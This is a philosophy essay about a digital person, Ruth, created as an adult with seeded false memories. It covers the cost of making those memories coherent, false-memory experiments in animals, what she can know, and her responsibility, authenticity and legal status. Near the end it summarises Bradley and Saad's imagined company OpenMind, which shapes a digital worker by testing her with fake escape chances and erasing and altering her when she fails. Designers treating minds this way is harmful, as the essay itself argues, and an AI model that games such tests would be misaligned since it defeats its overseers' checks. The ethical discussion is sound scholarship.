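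The two philosophers disagree less than this suggests. Chalmers wants to know how likely it is that we are in a small simulation, so he doesn't need seeding to be impossible. Even if there were a million one-person simulations for every large one with billions of people, most simulated people would live in the large ones. He still allows at least a one in ten chance that, if we are in a simulation, it is a small one. Ruth's makers only need to be able to make their own seeded town, however rare such towns are.

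### A village of a thousand people

Suppose they want a village of 1,000 adults in which everyone knows 150 of the others, and each pair who know each other share 100 remembered events. The number of events is

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 150}{2} \times 100 = 7{,}500{,}000$$

Two people remember each event, so the makers have to write 15 million memories, or 15,000 per villager. Over thirty years, each villager would have about 1.4 shared events a day, which seems reasonable for a village.

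Writing the events down would be cheap. At a hundred words each, they come to 750 million words, or roughly a billion tokens, which would cost about $10,000 with a language model priced at ten dollars per million tokens. Making all the events compatible is harder. Comparing every event with every other takes about $2.8 \times 10^{13}$ comparisons. Most of those are pointless, since a quarrel between two bakers can't easily contradict a wedding that neither of them attended. Comparing only events that share a villager reduces the number to about $1.1 \times 10^{11}$.

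A calendar reduces the number of comparisons much further. If the generator gives each event a time and place before writing the details, it can sort each villager's events by date and compare each one with the next. This takes about 15 million comparisons and catches anyone who has to be in two places at once. It doesn't catch a man who attends his friend's wedding and meets the friend for the first time ten years later. To catch that, the generator has to keep a short record for each of the 75,000 pairs of villagers, showing whether they are strangers, friends or no longer speaking, and update it with every event. Terrain is easier to generate because the shape of a hill depends mostly on the land next to it, while a villager's behavior can depend on a remark made fifteen years earlier.

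The villagers' memories don't have to agree perfectly, because real people's don't. If one event in a thousand still contained a contradiction after the repairs, 7,500 contradictions would remain, or 15 per villager. Most would never come up, and when one did, each villager would probably blame the other's memory.

The makers can also choose a case with far fewer constraints. Suppose Ruth gets off a train in a town where nobody has met her. Her memories have to fit together and agree with public facts, but she shares no events with anyone there, so nobody can contradict her about the exam. If she brings eleven friends, the twelve of them form 66 pairs and share 6,600 events, less than a thousandth of the village's total. But if one of them telephones home, the person who answers has to reply to whatever the caller says. That brings back Chalmers's Zoom problem, so the makers would do better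 to send the group somewhere without a telephone.

They could also leave memories unfinished until somebody needs them. Chalmers discusses similar shortcuts for physical objects in his *Online Appendices for Reality+*. If nobody watches a bowl of ice for a day, a simulation can skip the melting and work out how warm the water should be at the end. Simplifying a hurricane is risky, because the storm leaves traces that somebody might analyse later. Ruth's walk home from the exam is like the ice. Her file could record only that she walked home, and the weather could be filled in when she tried to remember it. The exam is riskier to leave unfinished, because her unease about sums has to be there from the first morning.

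If a program outside Ruth inserted the weather whenever she tried to recall it, that would be the mind control Chalmers sets aside. But her own brain could supply much of the missing detail, because people rebuild past scenes as they recall them and fill gaps with what usually happens. In 1995 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people short written accounts of events from their childhoods. Relatives had supplied the true accounts, and the researchers had invented one about getting lost in a shopping centre at about the age of five. In later interviews, six of the 24 still believed at least part of the invented story, and some added details of their own. A written paragraph was enough to produce these memories without anyone simulating the event, though the participants had been real children and had visited real shopping centres.

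Once Ruth has decided that it rained, everyone else's past has to include the rain too. In the village, the program would have to store her answer and either make her brother's memory agree with it or let the two of them argue.

### Whether the generator contains a child

Chalmers and Schwitzgebel's exchange is about simulated worlds, but extending it to a single childhood leads to a dilemma. Suppose the makers want memories that will still convince Ruth after she has thought about them for years. They build a generator that simulates a girl seeing the classroom, panicking at the third question, then going home and lying to her father about the result. If the simulation is crude, the memories may not convince Ruth. If it is detailed enough to get everything right, and we assume that a suitable program can be conscious, the girl may really be panicking, in which case somebody has lived the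 childhood.

Whether the girl's childhood was Ruth's depends on what the makers do next. If they let the girl grow up and load her final state, she is Ruth, and Ruth had a childhood. If they copy some of the girl's memories into a template, Ruth has quasi-memories of someone else's life, and the girl ceased to exist when the generator finished.

In *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers describes a machine that gives people the lives they want without controlling their decisions. It scans a customer's brain and runs millions of simulations of how that brain would react in different surroundings. When it finds one in which everything goes as the customer hoped, it plays those surroundings to the real brain. Chalmers sets aside the question of whether the simulations would be conscious, but Ruth's makers couldn't do that in good conscience. If they tried a thousand twenty-year childhoods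 and kept one, the other 999 girls would have lived 19,980 years between them. A girl might also sit the same exam forty times if her makers had to rerun the scene to repair contradictions.

A generator that uses less computation can avoid having anyone live the past only if it can make a memory from its contents, without first producing the experience. Landauer's estimate of how much people retain gives this some support, since it suggests that a woman of thirty remembers very little of an afternoon when she was fourteen. The makers would only have to write what she kept. They would also have to get the feelings right, and it is less clear that those can be written from a description.

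The generator must also work out how a girl would plausibly react without containing anything that has the reaction. Novelists seem to manage this. Chalmers thinks the events of a novel usually don't take place in the author's head, because the author has something more like a script heading for an outcome than a world that responds to whatever happens in it. He makes an exception for authors whose writing unfolds as a full interactive simulation, in which events might have the limited reality of events in a dream. Language models also write convincing childhood scenes, and even if such a model were conscious, the girl in its story might not be. But Chalmers finds it far from clear that anything could behave convincingly like a human without being conscious. That doubt is more serious for a character who has to answer questions for years than for one who appears in a finished scene.

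It must also be possible to make the memories coherent by planning them, without letting a life unfold to see what happens. The village calendar and its 75,000 records do this for dates and friendships, and nobody would think a table of dates contains a child. A planner can even work backwards, starting with a woman who tenses up over sums and inventing any exam that would explain why. Ruth's common sense is the part of her most likely to have logical depth, but the scenes don't have to supply it because it can come from a template.

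A generator could still simulate a few scenes in full where a summary wouldn't do. Even 15,000 scenes of ten minutes each would add up to only 2,500 hours of experience, or about 104 days, instead of thirty years. But the girl in each scene would need a seeded past too, because she would have to react as someone with Ruth's earlier life. She would exist only for the ten minutes of her scene, even if it was an unpleasant one, like the scene in which she fails an exam.

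If convincing memories of a childhood can only be generated by having someone live through it, the makers are responsible for what happens to that child. Writing an unhappy memory for the sake of realism would mean making a child unhappy. Schwitzgebel makes a related complaint about whoever might have simulated our own world. He argues that anyone able to design it could probably have prevented much of its suffering, so they must be cruel or at best grossly irresponsible. By that standard, seeding a past looks better than simulating it, provided nobody lives through the events while they are being generated, because a war that exists only in a village's memories and history books has killed nobody.

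### Memories written into mice and songbirds

Putting an invented memory into a brain is a separate problem from inventing it, and researchers have experimented with this in mice. In 2013 Steve Ramirez and colleagues made mice afraid of a place where nothing bad had happened to them, using a method they describe in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*. While a mouse explored a harmless box, A, the researchers labelled the active cells in part of its hippocampus so that light could later switch them on. They then gave the mouse electric shocks in another box, B, while shining light on the cells from A. When the mouse returned to A, it froze in fear. It froze very little in a new box, C, so it hadn't simply become afraid of boxes. The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* notes that reactivating cells in the dentate gyrus, one part of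 the hippocampus, produced the false memory, while reactivating cells in another part, CA1, didn't.

These mice had visited A and received shocks at different times, so the researchers had joined two real experiences. In 2019 Gisella Vetere and colleagues replaced both experiences with light. They used it to stimulate a spot in the mouse's smell system that responds to acetophenone, a sweet-smelling chemical, and at the same time to stimulate nerve fibres that signal reward or punishment. Later they let the mice choose between acetophenone and another smell. The mice moved towards or away from acetophenone, depending on which fibres the researchers had stimulated, though they had never smelled it before. *Fat sensory cues in early life program central response to food* reports a similar test with real food as the reward. Mice that received the light together with a sugary, fatty pellet then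 preferred acetophenone, while mice without the light-sensitive cells showed no preference.

Wenchan Zhao and colleagues, also in 2019, wrote something closer to a skill into the brains of young zebra finches. A young male normally learns his song by listening to an adult. The researchers kept young finches away from adult song and used light to activate a pathway into HVC, the brain area that controls singing. Birds that received longer pulses of light grew up to sing longer song elements, but the light didn't supply the rest of a normal song.

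The memories the researchers wrote were very simple. A mouse learned that one place was dangerous or that one smell was good, which takes about one bit, and a finch learned roughly one number. The brains also already had much of the structure they needed. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* points out that cells in HVC fire in sequence even in birds that have never had a tutor, and that hearing a song links it to those existing sequences. Zhao's light pulses probably adjusted a system that was already prepared to learn a song. Ruth's makers could set every simulated synapse exactly, without light, but to write her memory of the exam they would have to know how her brain represents a classroom it has never seen, a particular teacher and the order in which things happened.

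These experiments also didn't clearly produce a memory that nobody lived. Vetere's mice were awake, so stimulating their smell system may well have made them smell something, perhaps acetophenone, though none was in the room. The punishment signal may also have felt unpleasant. If Ruth's makers wrote her memories by running activity through her brain and letting her learn from it, they might be giving her a childhood in very short pieces. To be sure of avoiding that, they would have to change her connections while her program was stopped.

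### What Ruth could know

Suppose it all works, but Ruth begins to suspect that her past was written. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues that suspecting you are in a simulation means suspecting that your memories are invented and your background knowledge is worthless. In the film *Dark City*, somebody rearranges people's memories every day or so as part of something like an experiment, and he thinks that our simulators, if we have any, are as likely to be of that kind as any other. He also thinks that people who doubt the world around them usually don't doubt enough. Someone who really suspended belief would have to distrust everything from more than about half a second ago, including her memory of carrying the 2 in a sum.

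Chalmers rejects the first step. He thinks that tables and trees in a simulation are real, and so that someone can suspect she is simulated without doubting her memory. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, grants this but asks what reason she has to trust memories that, by her own account, are controlled by hidden agents with unknown motives.

Chalmers has the stronger argument if the simulation actually ran its own past, because a Ruth who grew up in the simulated town remembers things that happened there. For a seeded Ruth, Godfrey-Smith is right about the exam. The exam she remembers didn't happen in the simulation or anywhere else, and that is so even though the town's tables are real.

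Ruth's other beliefs are more reliable. She remembers where the coffee cups are, and she finds them there when she opens the cupboard, because the makers wrote her memory and stocked the cupboard from the same plan. Some philosophers think a belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a reliable source, even if the believer can't prove the source is reliable. On that view, Ruth knew where the cups were before she looked, although her memory of putting them there is false. She can know her address in the same way. She can also test her arithmetic by doing some, and her French by talking to a French speaker.

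Checking the exam is harder than it looks. Ruth could visit her old school and find her name in the register, and in an ordinary town that would be good evidence. Let $H$ be the claim that she really repeated the year, and $R$ the discovery of the record. Her odds should change according to

$$\frac{P(H \mid R)}{P(\text{not } H \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid H)}{P(R \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

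An ordinary school is much more likely to have the record if Ruth repeated the year than if she didn't, so the first fraction on the right is large. In a seeded town, the makers wrote the register to match her memory, so the record would be there either way. The fraction is then about 1, and finding her name there is no evidence that she repeated the year. Her brother's memories of that summer are no better evidence. The more carefully the makers solved the Seeding Challenge, the less Ruth can learn about her past by comparing sources.

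Ruth might try to reason her way out of the suspicion. Everything she knows about computers comes from her memories, so if they are false, she loses her reason for thinking that anyone could have seeded her. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, makes a similar objection to arguments that we are probably simulated. If their conclusion were true, we could no longer trust the science behind their premises. He recommends starting with very little credence that we are in a situation where our ordinary methods fail. That is sensible advice for most people, but it would lead Ruth to conclude wrongly that she wasn't seeded.

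Godfrey-Smith considers the same move for Boltzmann brains, which some physical theories predict will form by chance, with false memories. Chalmers endorses the reply that anyone who believed she was one would have to give up the physics that suggested it, and so would have no reason left to believe it. Godfrey-Smith thinks she would still have a reason for doubt that she didn't have before. Ruth would be in the same position. Her argument would remove her evidence that she was seeded without giving her any evidence that she wasn't.

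The makers could tell her which memories they invented. She would have to decide whether to trust them, but she would no longer face hidden agents whose motives she didn't know. Much still depends on how they handle mistakes. Schwitzgebel suggests that if people in a simulated city noticed inconsistencies, the makers might repair them afterwards and rewrite the inhabitants' memories. If Ruth's makers do that, she can't be sure even of what she remembers from this morning. If they finish their checks before they start the program and then leave her memory alone, her memory of walking past the school today is as reliable as anyone's.

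## Responsibility and authenticity in a person made as an adult

An engineer made Ruth as an adult, giving her an honest character and a false memory of her father walking back through the rain to return a stranger's umbrella. A week later, on her way to her first day of work, she found a purse with two hundred dollars in it and handed it in at the nearest shop, which seemed to her the obvious thing to do. It isn't clear whether Ruth deserves credit for handing in the purse, or whether she would deserve blame if the engineer had made her a thief and she had kept the money.

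The philosopher David Zimmerman calls someone in Ruth's position an instant agent, one who comes into existence fully formed, with no history of action. Philosophers use instant agents to test theories of free will. The debate over them is largely among compatibilists, who think people can act freely and be responsible even if earlier causes determined what they would do. Ruth can act freely and be responsible only if the compatibilists are right, because her computer calculates each of her states from the one before. The same would be true if she had grown up on that computer, so determinism is no reason to give her a childhood.

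### Standing behind a desire

According to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, persons differ from other creatures in having desires about their own desires. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) gives the example of someone who wants to exercise, also wants to relax, and wants to act on the first desire. In Frankfurt's view, she acts of her own free will if the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. He later added that she must have no reservations about the desire, and that it must fit reasonably well with the rest of her mind. He thought it made no difference how she came to have the desire, even if a manipulator had given her a whole new character. He wrote that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts" (quoted in McKenna, 2012, *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*).

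Ruth passes this test easily. She wanted to return the purse, was content to be someone who wanted to, and had no second thoughts.

Talbert (2009) reaches a similar conclusion in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* by asking what people react to when they blame someone. If a man trips Ruth's neighbour for a laugh, he shows how little he cares about her safety. She can be right about that without knowing how he became so callous. If Ruth had kept the purse, its owner would have had the same complaint against her as against any thief. Talbert's argument explains the owner's resentment well, but someone who thinks history matters will still ask whether Ruth ever had a fair chance to be different.

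Matheson (2018), in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, accepts that an implanted desire can fail to be one's own but denies that its history is the reason. In his example, Larry goes on stage to have a hypnotist cure his fear of clowns. The hypnotist instead implants a plan to rob a bank and makes Larry approve of it. Matheson agrees that Larry isn't responsible for the robbery, because in his view a mental state belongs to someone only if it is part of, or partly rests on, a coherent set of that person's psychological states. As a test, he imagines a narrator who knows everything in the person's mind and tries to tell an intelligible story about the act. The story has to explain why the person did it, how it fits who they are now and what they plan, and how they *believe* they became that sort of person.

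Ruth's false memory of the umbrella helps her here, because the story depends on what she believes about how she became honest. If Matheson's condition applies to instant agents, a well-written false past would help make her values her own. If her maker saved work by loading the honesty without any memories, she would find that value harder to explain.

### Taking responsibility, on evidence

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza think a person's history matters to responsibility. On their theory, people act from mechanisms such as deliberation and habit. The mechanism must respond to reasons, as Ruth's deliberation could on her first morning. It must also be the person's own, and she makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, explains that to do this she has to see that her choices have effects in the world, see herself as a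 fair target for reactions such as gratitude and resentment, and base both beliefs, in an appropriate way, on evidence. An ordinary child gets plenty of this evidence. For example, a boy who hits his sister sees her cry and then gets a scolding.

Ruth woke up with both beliefs, but the scoldings she remembers never happened.

Mele doubts that it matters where these beliefs came from. Someone who thinks history is irrelevant can agree that Ruth needs them and still ask why their origin matters. He describes Phil, a kind man who has concluded from philosophy that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight, without drawing on anything in Phil's experience. The next morning he spends several hours helping to build a house for charity, as he often does, and thinks he deserves some credit. Mele expects few readers to deny him that credit because his belief was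 implanted. Unlike Ruth, Phil has been kind for years, but his implanted belief, which is what Fischer and Ravizza's requirement concerns, is as artificial as hers.

Even if Fischer and Ravizza are right, Ruth's problem may not last long. By her first evening, the owner of the purse has thanked her, and her brother is annoyed because she forgot to ring him. Within a few weeks she could have enough evidence of her own for what she believed about herself when she woke. She would then be excused only for a short time after she started, and a childhood would be just one way to meet Fischer and Ravizza's requirement.

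### Losing a past and never having had one

The cases that make history seem important usually involve someone who had a past and lost it. In one of Mele's cases, which Cyr retells, Beth was rather cruel at school and worked for years to become kind. Chuck worked just as hard to lose his last scruples about torturing animals. While Beth sleeps, psychologists replace her values with Chuck's but leave her memories intact. She wakes wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but it fits her new values and she has no reservations, so she kills him. Frankfurt's view implies that she is responsible, which many people find hard to accept.

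Mele concludes that a person isn't responsible for an act if four things are true:

- For years, until the manipulators intervened, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
- She was responsible for having those values.
- The manipulators recently and suddenly transformed them, without her consent and through no fault of hers.
- As a result, she either can't bring herself to act otherwise, or could do so only because of other newly implanted values that are radically unlike the old ones.

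This requirement is negative because it only rules out a certain kind of history, whereas Fischer and Ravizza's positive requirement is that the person has already done certain things. Ruth meets Mele's requirement. She had no earlier values to erase, so none of the four conditions is true of her. The copied accountant, whom makers might edit to get a new person, could be in Beth's position. If he had spent years making himself scrupulous and the makers turned him into a cheat, he wouldn't be responsible for his first fraud, provided that he was still the same person.

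Mele stops at the negative requirement because of two imaginary kinds of people. One is Athena, who comes into existence by magic with many beliefs, desires and values, and can shed any of them. If she can do so instantly, she has only the values she is willing to keep from her first moment. She therefore seems able to be responsible for the first thing she does, which no positive requirement allows. Mele claims only that if Athena is possible, positive requirements are false. He has never claimed that she is possible, and he notes that on Davidson's view of Swampman she would have no thoughts to act on.

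Mele's thought experiment about "minutelings" avoids Davidson's objection. In it, scientists grow cloned human bodies, keep them unconscious for years and exercise their muscles. They then give each body the complete psychological profile of a real person, including pseudo-memories that match that person's memories. The minuteling wakes and can live for no more than a minute. Mele imagines a minuteling facing a serious moral decision, and the person whose profile it has in an exactly similar situation. He thinks the minuteling really has beliefs and values, because of how it got them, but he doesn't take a side on whether it is responsible for its decision.

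The case is difficult partly because the minuteling and the donor might be the same person in two places. If so, the minuteling would have acted many times before, and the case would not be evidence about agents without a past. Mele thinks they are two people. He also suggests that someone who isn't responsible for any part of the state she acts from might lack *full-blown* responsibility for the act.

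A Ruth copied from someone else is much like a minuteling with more time. She is less like Athena. McKenna points out that most adults can't drop their important values at will, and says that he couldn't stop caring about his wife's welfare if he tried. A Ruth with an ordinary human mind couldn't shed her honesty either, so the argument for Athena's responsibility doesn't apply to her. Nor does it apply to the rest of us. (A digital mind's makers could give it this power. In a story by the science fiction writer Greg Egan that Cyr discusses, a man called Mark adjusts what he enjoys with imaginary sliders.)

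One kind of responsibility does need a past, and McKenna thinks everyone in the debate should accept this. A driver too drunk to control the car is responsible for a crash because she chose to drink. If someone had forced her to drink, she wouldn't be. This responsibility derives from an earlier free act, and on her first morning Ruth has no earlier acts. If her makers gave her a vile temper, nobody could blame her for having let it develop, only for how she acted on it. After a year, people could reasonably ask what she had done about it.

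### A child's first responsible act

Ordinary people don't choose their first values either. Cyr's defence of Frankfurt centres on this point. If anyone ever acts freely, her first free act must come from a character she had no control over. If she had to have shaped that character freely, she would have needed an earlier free act, and another before that, and nobody has an infinite past. Cyr concludes that manipulated people and designed artificial intelligences can act freely too, though to a lesser degree. He compares degrees of freedom to a tennis serve, over which a beginner has some control and gains more with skill. Someone becomes freer as she examines the values she started with and changes some of them.

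Cyr takes the idea from Egan's story. Mark's brain damage has left him unable to feel pleasure, and surgeons repair it with a network based on records from 4,000 dead men. At first he likes all music and finds everyone beautiful, because some donor did. He narrows his tastes himself and chooses to fall in love with Julia, who leaves him because she doesn't want a relationship with 4,000 dead men. Mark eventually decides that his parents and millions of ancestors were already in his head, so a few thousand more people make little difference, and a Ruth built from a template could say the same.

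Philosophers disagree about how far the comparison with children goes. In a later paper that Mele discusses, McKenna thinks a child's starting values are just luck, so it doesn't matter how the child got them when he first acts on them. McKenna limits this to children who develop gradually, and adds that some values are so objectionable that they impair a child's moral agency. Ishtiyaque Haji holds that a person can be responsible without having a past, but that anyone who has a past must have the right sort to be responsible. An abstract on PhilArchive places his work with Stefaan Cuypers on "magical agents" between the view that history matters and the view that it doesn't.

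Mele gives the example of Mickey, a nice little boy who is kind to a playmate in what may be his first responsible act. An instant agent with Mickey's exact psychology does the same, and Mele doesn't lean either way on whether that agent is responsible. But if manipulators replaced Mickey's values overnight with those of a little rascal, and he then gleefully did something unkind, Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame him. Mickey wasn't responsible for anything before that day, but he had learned from the results of his actions and changed some of his behaviour. He had a little control over what he valued, and the manipulators erased the values he had developed.

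An instant adult like Ruth didn't help choose her values, but that can't be what stops her from being responsible for acting on them. Children also start with values they didn't help choose. If that ruled out responsibility, no child could ever begin to be responsible, and neither could any adult.

But the comparison with a child is limited, because a child's first responsible acts are small, such as Mele's example of helping a playmate find his shoes. By the time a child is big enough to do serious harm, he has spent years seeing how his actions affect other people. Ruth could do serious harm on her first morning. Mele suspects that instant agents are hard to judge because stories about them combine a beginner's lack of history with an adult's crime. If Cyr is right about degrees of responsibility, it seems fair to give Ruth a little credit for the purse, as we would a child, and to be cautious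 about giving her full blame for a murder on the same day. That caution should fade as she lives with her values and has chances to change them, though nobody has worked out how quickly.

No one chose Mickey's starting values to make him behave in a particular way, whereas an engineer deliberately made Ruth honest. Frankfurt thought this difference doesn't affect whether the resulting person is responsible. Even if he was right, it affects who else is responsible. If Ruth's makers had designed her to steal and she took the purse, its owner would have a complaint against them as well as her.

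### What a false past does to authenticity

Ruth could be responsible for returning the purse and still be living an inauthentic life. In *Does Memory Modification Threaten Our Authenticity?*, Erler (2010) compares several accounts of authenticity. On one often attributed to Frankfurt, people are authentic if they act on desires they wholeheartedly identify with. Existentialists also require honesty and taking responsibility for one's choices. On Erler's own account, authenticity is being faithful to one's true self when that is valuable. By the true self he means the central features that shape a person's life, such as character, commitments and self-image. People can change these features and don't have to approve of them.

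Erler applies these ideas to cases of people who edit their memories. Carl, an abused child who became a violent criminal, shoots a policeman and goes to prison. In exchange for parole, he lets doctors replace his worst memories, and he ends up believing that he has committed no crimes and had a childhood without problems. Carl may be wholehearted about his choice, but his life is no longer truthful. Elisabeth was bullied at school and avoids her former classmates, who have never apologised. She has her memories made less painful and is then happy to forgive everyone. She hasn't deceived herself about any fact, but Erler thinks her choice is inauthentic because she has given up a reasonable response that was part of who she was.

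Ruth can't make Elisabeth's mistake when she wakes, because she has no earlier self to betray. But she already has a true self in Erler's sense, since his definition counts the traits people actually have and doesn't require them to have developed gradually. She could therefore betray it later, for instance by asking her makers to make her less sensitive because her colleagues are less sensitive than she is.

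Ruth resents her maths teacher for making her repeat a year, which never happened. Erler thinks resentment needs a reason, such as a friend's betrayal, and it is reasonable for Elisabeth to resent her classmates because they did bully her. If Ruth found out that nobody had made her repeat a year, she would have no reason to stay true to the grudge, however much it had shaped her. The same applies to her gratitude to her father for sitting up with her when she was ill, unless her makers copied the memory from someone whose father did. She has more reason to stay true to her love for her brother, because he exists and is fond of her, although some of what she thanks him for never happened.

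Carl's problem does apply to Ruth. She has a false belief about her childhood, as he does, and much of her self-image is based on it. She didn't choose to be deceived, so she has made no inauthentic choice. But Erler thinks it is valuable to remember important experiences at least roughly correctly and to live by that knowledge. Ruth can't do this as long as she believes what she remembers.

### Telling her

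If her makers tell Ruth what she is, she keeps her memories but no longer has to believe them. She can also properly test whether her values are autonomous. The philosopher David DeGrazia, whose account Erler discusses, says a preference is autonomous only if the person identifies with it, and if that identification doesn't come mainly from influences she would find alienating on careful reflection. While Ruth is deceived, she can only reflect on her father and the umbrella, and approve of an influence that never existed. Once she knows the truth, she can think about the engineer. She might decide that someone who wanted the town to have honest people in it had done her no harm, but she might feel differently if she learned that the company made her honest so that she would never question her hours.

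Cyr rejects the objection that free will requires knowing where one's psychology came from, because nearly everyone would then lack free will. Most people have only a rough idea of how their parents, school and luck formed them. Cyr's reply seems right about free will, but it doesn't excuse the makers for giving someone a detailed false account of how she was formed, which is different from leaving her with a rough idea.

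Ruth's makers might say that telling her the truth would be cruel. Erler allows that a victim like Carl could be right to erase memories of abuse if nothing else would relieve the suffering, so truthfulness doesn't always come first. But Carl was suffering before his doctors arrived, whereas Ruth's makers would be citing a danger they had created by writing the false past and letting her believe it. They could instead have given her the memories without the feeling that they were hers, which R.B. lost after his cycling accident, and told her why it was missing.

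A maker may have less kind reasons for keeping quiet. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes an imaginary company, OpenMind, that looks for the mental state in which its digital worker, Emma, does the most office work. It finds that she does the most when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation. This is the simplest kind of loaded background, and the company can load it again every morning.

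### What makers owe the people they make

Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that anyone who creates a digital mind with moral status must consider its welfare, and that a mind able to judge its own creation should be likely to approve of having been created. They don't think it is generally wrong to design a mind with particular motivations, so on their view Ruth's engineer did nothing wrong just by making her honest.

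They also see that a maker could abuse these rules by writing approval into the file. They therefore add that makers should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created. They want informed consent before a capable mind does any work, but don't regard that consent as enough protection, since makers can engineer it too. As one safeguard, they mention letting an earlier saved copy of a mind inspect and veto later changes. This would protect Ruth from her second day onwards, but it can't help with her first values, because no earlier copy of her existed.

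Emma's case shows how much adjustment and testing might go into making a person as an adult. OpenMind builds her in 2080 from brain scans of thousands of volunteers, setting many of her parameters to averages. The averaged mind does not work. The company adjusts her by trial and error for the equivalent of several million years before her thinking resembles dreaming or psychosis, and for about another million before it is coherent. It then puts her through invented bereavements and betrayals and gives her fake chances to escape. Whenever she chooses badly, it erases her memory, changes her and tries again. This stage alone takes about ten million subjective years, as long as half a million twenty-year childhoods. By the end she holds her values deeply, and they feel authentic to her.

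Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs Emma. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her thoughts, confines her, stunts her abilities, exploits her labour and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. They argue that anyone who wants to align such a mind with human goals could easily commit each of these wrongs and would have to avoid or justify all of them. They don't predict that such treatment will happen or claim that it would be typical. They apply the same argument to successors of today's AI models, if those merit moral consideration. They think a one percent chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a person's is enough to require a justification for how she is treated.

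One defence is that the makers could design a mind to want its role. The philosopher Steve Petersen imagines a "Person-o-matic" that produces people to order, including people who want above all to serve. Bradley and Saad reply that Emma's makers don't have such a machine. The makers need the long training because they can't write her values at the start, and she can't consent to a process that produces her consent. Bradley and Saad also doubt that the machine would be acceptable, partly because a willing servant may never get the chance to reflect on its values and revise them.

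If Ruth's makers can write her values straight into her file, their method is closer to the Person-o-matic, and they may avoid putting her through most of what Emma goes through. But that depends on how they test the file. Suppose they ran Ruth for a morning, saw her keep the purse she found, deleted her, and adjusted her honesty before trying again. They might delete 399 Ruths before one handed the purse in. The worry that generating a convincing childhood could mean simulating a real child would then extend to the deleted Ruths, who might have been real adults.

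### One day old and thirty

Courts would have trouble deciding whether Ruth is legally an adult. In New York, a minor is anyone under eighteen, and Ruth is one day old. If the law counted calendar time, she would come of age in eighteen years, but a mind running at a thousand times normal speed would have to wait 18,000 subjective years. If the law counted subjective time, that mind would come of age in 6.6 days, while Ruth, who runs at normal speed, would still need eighteen years. Neither rule suits someone who can already read a lease, whereas a test of what she understands would make her an adult at once.

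Treating Ruth as a minor would at least give her makers some duties. In New York, parents and guardians must provide food, clothing, shelter and education if they can, and must protect a child from harm. For a digital mind, food and shelter would presumably mean electricity and computing power. But applying the rules on child labor would look odd, because Ruth went to work on her first morning and New York allows children under fourteen to do very few jobs.

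Minors need guardians because they don't understand enough to look after their own interests and because they depend on other people. Ruth understands as much as any other adult, but she depends on whoever controls her computer, who can pause, copy or change her without anyone outside noticing. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital minds may need something like the services that protect children from abuse, with some ability to inspect privately owned computers. This would suit Ruth better than a guardian who signs contracts for her. She should keep this protection past any age of majority, because she will always depend on a computer.

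The guardian shouldn't be her maker, who may profit from her obedience. Bradley and Saad discuss an officer inside the company who would defend Emma's interests, but consider this far from sufficient, because one company can't secure her a say in the wider laws and institutions that affect her. It might also help if, for her first year or so, Ruth's makers shared liability for any harm that came from values they had written. That would fit the idea that she starts with reduced responsibility and give them a reason to write her carefully.

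### Choosing for a child and choosing for an adult

Children don't freely choose their values either. They spend years dependent on people they didn't pick and can't leave, and they absorb a language, often a religion, and many opinions before they can question them. Some suffer badly, as the children in Romania's institutions did. A maker who starts a digital person, Ruth, at the age of thirty spares her all of this. Unlike a newborn, she can argue with her makers on her first day.

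But parents have much less control than a maker does. A child resists, misunderstands and makes friends her parents dislike. While her values are still forming, she changes some of them because of what happens to her. Her parents can't look at the result, undo the last five years and try again. Ruth's makers can choose every value she starts with, and can also make her pleased with their choice. So starting as an adult protects Ruth from the helplessness of childhood, but gives her makers more power over who she is than any parent has had.

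How much this wrongs Ruth seems to depend on what else her makers put in the file. OpenMind gives Emma a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values so that she will never revise them. If Ruth's makers leave that out, tell her where her honesty came from and let her keep whatever she later decides, she is in much the same position as a thoughtful person leaving home at eighteen. She might give up her honesty, and her makers would have to allow that for the honesty to be her own.
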